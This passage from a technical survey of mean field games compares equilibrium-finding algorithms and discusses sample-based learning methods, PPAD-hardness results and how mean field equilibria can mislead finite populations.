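The larger games seem easy. Repeated best responses solve them almost exactly, which suggests that the crowd has little influence on the best policy. With 25 states and ten possible successors for each move, the population probably stays spread out, and the random effects of different states largely cancel. Online mirror descent should do well on these games if it runs for long enough. After $K$ rounds, an action that costs $\Delta$ more than the best one has a relative weight of $e^{-K\eta\Delta}$. With $\eta=0.01$, $K=100$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the worse action is still 61 per cent as likely as the best, so a step size that is too small could explain the method's poor scores. Boltzmann policy iteration has a permanent bias, since at any positive temperature it sometimes chooses inferior actions.

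Increasing the number of states to 400, with six actions, did not change the methods' ranking much. In the M/A games, the methods based on best responses and the policy iterations without a softmax kept their average exploitability below 0.001, while the particle swarm's was about 5.3. The swarm took 432 seconds, fictitious play 274, and the other methods between 173 and 181. In the A/M games, the same methods stayed below 0.02 and the swarm ended at 5.4.

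The ranking therefore does not follow the coupling classes in any simple way. In every random game in the table, the crowd affects transitions, so neither the usual monotonicity condition nor the theorems for potential games apply. The ranking seems to depend as much on what each algorithm returns, how its parameters were chosen and how strongly the crowd matters as on the type of coupling.

### How to read the comparison

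Magnino and colleagues recommend trying repeated best responses first, since a game they solve in a few rounds needs no more sophisticated method. They also advise including the particle swarm as a baseline on small problems, testing several kinds of game, and showing the equilibrium as well as its exploitability. Parameters within a single game are worth varying too. Magnino and colleagues prove that the coordination game is contractive if the switching cost $C$ exceeds $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is the crowding cost and $\gamma$ the discount factor. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With $C=\alpha=2$, one of the variants they tested, it fails for every positive $\gamma$, and an agent who discounts the future only slightly can gain by leaving a crowded state.

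The evidence covers stationary games with at most a few hundred states, where a program can compute action values, distributions and exploitability from the known model. In a preliminary test on the beach game, fictitious play reached a similar final exploitability when reinforcement learning replaced the exact best response. The evidence does not cover continuous games or games with a finite horizon, the setting of Tang and Song's theorems.

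More importantly for smoothed policy iteration, the benchmark includes neither SPI1 nor SPI2. Its fictitious play averages both policies and distributions, but its distribution-averaging policy iteration averages only distributions. In the two-road example, the unaveraged policy has an exploitability of at least 2 minutes, while the averaged policy approaches equilibrium. Averaging the policies in distribution-averaging policy iteration would add little computation, and a rerun with this change could separate the effect of the less computationally demanding policy update from the effect of returning an unaveraged policy.

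## Can agents learn the equilibrium from samples, and when is the problem intractable?

The exact methods assume that the algorithm has formulas for the costs and transition probabilities, can compute the value function of any policy without error, and can evaluate costs and transitions at any population distribution. Drivers learning a road network can do none of this. Researchers have removed the assumptions one at a time, and each removal requires either more data or stronger conditions on the game.

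### Learning values from experience

An agent that does not know the model can still observe its own costs and moves. Suppose it takes action $a$ at $x$, pays $c$, arrives at $x'$ and takes action $a'$ there. Temporal-difference learning then changes its estimate of the action value by

$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow Q(x,a)-\beta\,\big[Q(x,a)-c-\gamma\,Q(x',a')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ a step size. If the old estimate is 10, the cost 1, the estimate at the next step 8 and $\gamma=0.9$, the observation suggests a value of 8.2, and a step of $\beta=0.1$ moves the estimate to 9.82. Many such updates evaluate the current policy without using any transition probabilities. However, the estimates are noisy. The error of an average over $n$ independent samples falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples even for a single average.

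This change removes the first two assumptions but not the third. Many sampling algorithms still need a simulator that returns a cost and a next state for any distribution the program specifies. For a road network, that would mean placing thousands of drivers in chosen positions before each observation.

### N agents on one trajectory

Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, removed the third assumption. In their setting, $N$ agents play a discounted game that never restarts, and the algorithm controls only their policies. Everyone starts with the most random policy. Each round then has two steps:

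1. All agents keep the current policy $q_k$, and one of them estimates its action values $Q_k$ by temporal-difference learning. Between updates it waits about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ periods, so that the population and its own position can settle.
2. All agents adopt the new policy
$$q_{k+1}(\cdot|x)=\arg\min_p\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,Q_k(x,a)+\Omega(p)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\big|p-q_k(\cdot|x)\big|^2\Big\}.$$

Here $\Omega$ is a strongly convex penalty on uneven randomisation, such as the entropy penalty from the previous section. The last term keeps the new policy close to the old one. If $\Omega(p)=\tfrac\tau2|p|^2$ and every action keeps a positive probability, the minimiser is a weighted average of the old policy and the greedy policy of the penalised game, with weight $\tau\eta/(1+\tau\eta)$ on the greedy policy. The update is then the averaging step of SPI1 with a constant weight.

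The theorem needs neither a potential nor monotonicity. Its conditions are:

- Costs and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to changes in the distribution.
- The population settles under every policy. Let $K_x$ be the largest distance (between 0 and 2) between the next-state distributions of two agents who take the same action in different states, $K_a$ the same for different actions in one state, and $K_m$ the sensitivity of transitions to the crowd. Then $K_m+\tfrac12K_x+\tfrac12K_a$ must be below 1.
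- Every policy that the algorithm produces keeps each action's probability above a fixed floor, and an agent following such a policy can reach every state within some fixed time.
- The penalty is strong enough to make a round a contraction. One round multiplies the distance between two policies by less than $L/\rho+1/(\eta\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty and $L$ measures how strongly action values react to the policy, so $\rho$ must exceed $L$.

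Under these conditions, the final policy is on average within $\varepsilon+C/\sqrt N$ of the penalised game's equilibrium after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)$ periods. Yardim and colleagues compare this with earlier sampling methods, which need about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ or $\varepsilon^{-4|A|}$ samples, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With three actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the three rates are $10^2$, $10^4$ and $10^{12}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

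The term $C/\sqrt N$ arises because the share of agents in each state fluctuates when the population is finite. If each agent is in a given state with probability one half, the share in that state typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points when $N=100$ and by 0.5 points when $N=10{,}000$. Longer learning does not reduce this error.

The second condition excludes many ordinary games. On the seven-position beach, agents at positions 0 and 6 cannot reach a common position in one period, so $K_x=2$ and the condition fails no matter how weakly visitors affect one another.

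The fourth condition can be much stricter than necessary, because it ignores the direction of the agents' reactions. In the commuting game from the previous section, the short road takes $10s$ minutes when a share $s$ uses it, and the long road takes 8. Congestion pushes commuters back toward equilibrium, so with the quadratic penalty, one round multiplies a small error in $s$ by $(1-5\eta)/(1+\tau\eta)$. A bound that uses only the sizes of the reactions has $1+5\eta$ in the numerator, so it guarantees a contraction only for $\tau>5$. A penalty that large moves the equilibrium share from 0.8 to below 0.65. Yet with exact values and no penalty, the iteration converges to 0.8 for any $\eta<0.4$.

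Yardim and colleagues left open whether occasionally changing the reference policy could remove the bias the penalty introduces. The proximal point method of Isobe, Abe and Ariu does this for monotone finite-horizon games, but it assumes a known model.

### Agents that learn independently

In the algorithm above, a coordinator copies one agent's update to all the others. In a second version, each agent updates its own policy from its own states, actions and costs. The agents need only agree in advance on the schedule and step sizes. The error bound has the same form, but the number of samples rises to about $\varepsilon^{-2-a}$, where $a\ge0$ depends on the game.

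The extra exponent arises because agents make different estimation errors, so their policies drift apart, but the equilibrium requires them all to use the same policy. Suppose each round doubles the disagreement and halves the distance to equilibrium. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, and an early disagreement grows by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ over those rounds. The early estimates must then be $1/\varepsilon$ times more accurate, which raises the number of samples from $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to $\varepsilon^{-4}$. If the game is smooth enough that disagreements do not grow, $a=0$. Yardim and colleagues suspect that the larger exponent may come from their proof.

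### Updating values and population together

The algorithm of Yardim and colleagues finishes an evaluation before it changes the policy. Zhang, Chen and Di (2025), in *Stochastic Semi-Gradient Descent for Learning Mean Field Games with Population-Aware Function Approximation*, remove this separation. A single agent keeps an estimate $Q$ of its action values and an estimate $M$ of the population. After each move it applies the temporal-difference update to $Q$, and with the same step size $\beta$ it shifts $M$ toward its new state $x'$:

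$$M\leftarrow M-\beta\,(M-\delta_{x'}),$$

where $\delta_{x'}$ puts all its weight on $x'$. The agent's policy always follows from the current $Q$, for instance through a softmax.

Let $e_Q$ and $e_M$ be the distances of the two estimates from equilibrium. Up to constants, the average update changes half their squares at rates of at most

$$-e_Q^2+L\,e_Q(e_Q+e_M)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -e_M^2+L\,e_M(e_Q+e_M),$$

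where $L$ measures how strongly costs, transitions and policy react to the estimates. With $L=0.2$, $e_Q=1$ and $e_M=0.1$, the second bound is $+0.012$, so the population estimate may get worse. The first is $-0.78$, and the sum is clearly negative. In general the sum is at most $-(1-2L)(e_Q^2+e_M^2)$, so the combined error falls whenever $L<\tfrac12$. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why their method is more stable than alternating between complete best responses and complete population updates.

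For large or continuous spaces, they write $Q$ as a weighted sum of given functions of state and action, and $M$ as a weighted sum of given distributions, so a moderate number of coefficients describes both. These forms are exact in what they call linear mean field games, where transitions and costs are linear in those functions. In such games, the method converges to the equilibrium under a contraction condition. Under a weaker condition, which allows policies without regularisation, it reaches only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In other games, the limit is the equilibrium of a projected problem, and its distance from the true equilibrium depends on how well the chosen functions fit.

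The method partly restores an assumption that the $N$-agent algorithm had removed, because at each step the environment must return the cost and next state that correspond to the agent's current estimate $M$. A simulator can do that, but in a real crowd the cost and next state depend on the crowd's actual distribution.

### Continuous states and actions

Actor–critic methods learn a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and use the value function to improve the policy. Fouque, Laurière and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control*, add a running estimate of the population and update the three at different speeds. If the population estimate changes slowest, the agent has time to find a best response to a nearly fixed population, and the limit is a Nash equilibrium. If it changes fastest, it follows every change in the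 policy, and the limit is the outcome a planner would choose. In the one-period market from an earlier section, the first ordering would lead to the competitive output of 2 and the second to the cartel output of 1.14.

The convergence theorem for the game rests on strong assumptions. The value function must be linear in a fixed set of features, although the algorithm uses neural networks. For every fixed population, the learning equations for actor and critic must have a single limit that attracts all starting points. The equation for the population must also have such a limit, and this assumption replaces the monotonicity or potential condition used in other convergence results. In the displacement game, a slowly updated mean $a$ follows $\dot a=-(1+\theta)a$, so the assumption holds for $\theta>-1$, the same range in which averaging converges. The proof also assumes that the limiting policy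 is optimal, but a zero gradient in the policy's parameters ensures only that no small change of parameters helps.

The theorem also limits how different the next-state distributions from any two states can be. Fouque and colleagues test the method on linear-quadratic problems with explicit solutions, but those problems violate this condition, because agents who start far enough apart on an unbounded line have almost no next position in common. The tests therefore give evidence about the method where the theorem doesn't apply, but they don't check the theorem itself.

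In *Learning Mean-Field Games through Mean-Field Actor-Critic Flow*, Zhou, Zhou and Hu (2025) study finite-horizon games and model learning as a continuous-time process. The actor follows the gradient of the expected cost, the critic reduces the mismatch between predicted and realised costs along simulated paths, and the population moves gradually toward the distribution that the current policy generates. They prove that a weighted sum of the actor, critic and population errors shrinks exponentially when the critic learns fast enough and the population changes slowly enough. In a model of banks that lend to one another, after 18 minutes of training on one graphics processor, the policy's expected cost differed from the exact equilibrium's by 0.05 per cent and its controls by 2.5 per cent.

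The theorem assumes noise in every direction, strong convexity in the control, a unique equilibrium, and smooth, bounded policies and distributions throughout the run. It doesn't restrict the sign or strength of the coupling, and without such a restriction the conclusion can fail. A counterexample is the planar displacement game in which the averaged mean circles the equilibrium forever, modified so that the coupling levels off smoothly for distant means instead of displacements being capped. This game satisfies the assumptions, and its only equilibrium is 0. Near 0 the best response to a mean $a$ is $2a-2Ja$, where $J$ is a quarter turn, so a slow population moves in the direction $(2a-2Ja)-a = a-2Ja$. This direction has a positive component along $a$, so the population moves away from the equilibrium.

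The error seems to be in the actor estimate, which bounds the effect of a moving population by a multiple of the policy's excess cost. In the one-dimensional displacement game, the excess cost of a displacement $q$ is $\tfrac12(q+\theta a)^2$. When $a$ moves, the excess cost changes at the rate $\theta(q+\theta a)\dot a$. This rate is proportional to the square root of the excess cost, so it is much larger than the bound when the excess is small.

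### Averaging neural networks

SPI1 averages policies, which is easy when a policy is a table or a grid of values. But averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not average the policies they represent. For example, $v\tanh(wx)$ is the same policy, $\tanh x$, for $(v,w)=(1,1)$ and $(v,w)=(-1,-1)$, but averaging these parameters gives $(0,0)$, which is the policy 0. Storing every past network avoids this, but memory and running time grow with the number of rounds.

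*Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* uses two remedies. For fictitious play, it trains one additional network on stored data to imitate the mixture of past policies. For online mirror descent, it adds a regularisation term to the training target so that the newest network represents the sum of past action values and the program can discard the older networks. Both remedies introduce a fitting error in every round, which the convergence proofs for the exact algorithms do not cover.

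Another approach, used by Zhou and colleagues, is to smooth the population instead of the policy. They store the population as a network for the gradient of its log density, which avoids having to normalise a density in many dimensions. In each round they draw samples from this network, pair them with samples from the current policy so that the total squared distance is smallest, and move each sample part of the way to its partner. If one crowd is at 0 and the other at 2, averaging them equally in SPI2 leaves half the people at each place, while moving the paired samples halfway puts them all at 1. The convexity argument for SPI2 relies on its own kind of averaging, so it does not carry over to this method.

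Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Mean-Field Games with Regenerative Reformulation*, represent the population by particles, each with its own time and position. One round works as follows:

1. A random batch of particles advances by a single time step under the current policy. Particles that have reached the final time restart from the initial distribution.
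2. The value network learns to satisfy the one-step relation that the value at a point equals the expected cost of the next step plus the expected value after it.
3. The policy network learns to minimise the same one-step cost, averaged over the sampled points.

Squaring the error of a single random transition in step 2 would add the noise variance to the training loss, so the method multiplies the error by a test function and averages over the particles before squaring. A second network is trained to find the test function that reveals the largest remaining error.

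Because most particles stay put in a given round, the population keeps most of its old distribution, which has a smoothing effect like a small constant weight. It also slows the particles down. With 50 time steps and a tenth of the particles moving each round, a particle takes about 500 rounds to cross the whole horizon. However, the method scales to high dimensions because no round simulates complete paths or needs a grid, and Fang and colleagues report good results in up to 10,000 dimensions. They expect the particles to approach the equilibrium distribution as the number of rounds and particles grows, and support this with experiments.

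### When finding an equilibrium is hard

All the guarantees above require a contraction, a stable limit or similar structure. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) shows that some structure is unavoidable. Its results use the complexity class PPAD, which contains every problem that translates efficiently into the following one. A short program describes a huge directed graph in which every node has at most one predecessor and one successor. The problem is to find another end of a path, given one. Another end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems.

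| Game | Structure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon, crowd affects only costs | Monotone | Fictitious play and online mirror descent converge |
| Two periods, crowd affects only costs | Costs built from sums, products, maxima and minima of the shares | PPAD-complete |
| Two periods, crowd affects only costs | Costs linear in the shares | PPAD-complete if the required accuracy is part of the input |
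| Stationary | Regularised and contractive | About $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples suffice |
| Stationary, crowd affects transitions | Transitions built like the costs in the second row | Finding a stationary distribution of one fixed policy is PPAD-complete |

The problem in the last row involves no optimisation, because the policy is already known. When the population affects the transition probabilities, predicting where it can settle may still be as hard as solving a general game.

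The proof for linear costs turns any two-player game into a mean field game. Half the population starts in the role of player 1 and half in the role of player 2. In the first period, each agent picks one of its player's strategies. In the second, it incurs the expected cost of that strategy against the other half's mixture of strategies. An equilibrium of the population is then exactly a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game.

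The hard instances in this construction lie outside the two classes of coupling that smoothed policy iteration can handle, monotone couplings and those with a potential. Let $A$ and $B$ be the cost matrices of the two players, and let $d$ and $e$ be the changes in the two halves' shares from one crowd to another. The monotonicity sum is $2\,d^{\top}(A+B)\,e$. Reversing $e$ reverses its sign, so the coupling is monotone only if the sum is always zero, which means that the game is zero-sum apart from terms that do not affect anyone's choice. Linear programming solves such games efficiently. If $A=B$, the coupling has a potential, and the pair of strategies with the lowest common cost is an equilibrium, which a program can find by searching the matrix.

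There is no general polynomial-time method for couplings that are only Lipschitz, unless PPAD-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. This worst-case result is weak evidence about the difficulty of a particular game with a few states, such as the beach game.

Under the stronger conjecture that the path problem takes essentially exponential time, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) strengthens the hardness result for ordinary games. It extends a lower bound of roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the game, to every fixed accuracy below 1 when costs lie between 0 and 1. The two-role construction carries this bound over to mean field games. With $k$ players, the population splits into $k$ equal groups, and an exploitability of $\varepsilon/k$ ensures that no group can gain more than $\varepsilon$. Finding such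 a policy is therefore hard even at a tolerance that doesn't shrink as the number of states grows. In the two-period theorem of Yardim and colleagues, the tolerance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states.

Solving a game with finitely many agents directly can sometimes give a smaller error than the usual mean field error of order $n^{-1/2}$. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, studies one-shot games in which each of $n$ players has a payoff that depends only on their own strategy and how many others choose each strategy, but payoffs may differ between players. For a fixed number of strategies, earlier polynomial-time algorithms find equilibria with error $n^{-1+\alpha}$ for any fixed $\alpha>0$. Liu proves, under the same conjecture, that reaching error $1/n$ requires about $n^{\log n}$ steps with three strategies. The proof depends on differences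 between the players, so it does not apply to a population of identical agents.

### When the equilibrium misleads a finite population

Even an exact mean field equilibrium may be a poor policy for $N$ agents. Yardim and colleagues bound what one agent can gain by deviating when all the others use it over $H$ periods. Let $L$ now be the factor by which one period can enlarge a difference between two crowds. The gain is at most of order

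$$\frac{H^2\,(1-L^H)}{(1-L)\sqrt N},$$

or $H^3/\sqrt N$ if $L=1$. For $L>1$ the bound grows exponentially with the horizon.

If the crowd does not affect transitions, a direct argument gives a much smaller bound on the possible gain. The agents then move independently, so in every period the expected total difference between the shares of agents in each state and their predicted values is at most $\sqrt{|S|/N}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Costs change in proportion, so the possible gain is of order $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$, and the gain per period does not grow with the horizon.

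If the crowd does affect transitions, exponential growth can occur. Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which agents are on the left or the right, choose one of two actions, and then move to a side with a probability that exaggerates the current imbalance. With infinitely many agents, an evenly split population stays evenly split, and the only equilibrium is to choose between the actions at random. With $N$ agents, chance creates an initial imbalance of about $1/\sqrt N$, which grows roughly fivefold every two periods. It becomes large after about 9 periods with a million agents and about 17 with $10^{12}$. Soon everyone is on one side, where choosing at random is a poor policy. Unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, a deviating agent gains an amount proportional to $H$.

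The same mechanism affects stationary games. If the population dynamics never enlarge differences between crowds, the possible gain is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$. Without that property, the possible gain in some games is at least of order $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$, for discount factors $\gamma$ above about 0.71. The table lists values of this lower bound without its constant.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Bound for a million agents | Increase in $N$ that halves the bound |
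|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.003 | 5-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 96-fold |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | about $6\times10^{20}$-fold |

For comparison, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.001 for a million agents. A patient agent in such a game can therefore gain substantially by deviating, even in the largest realistic population. In the finite-horizon example, the agents would do better with a fixed policy suited to the lopsided crowd they actually form. This policy is not a mean field equilibrium, but an agent can gain only order $(\ln N)/H$ per period by deviating from it, so it is the better guide over long horizons.
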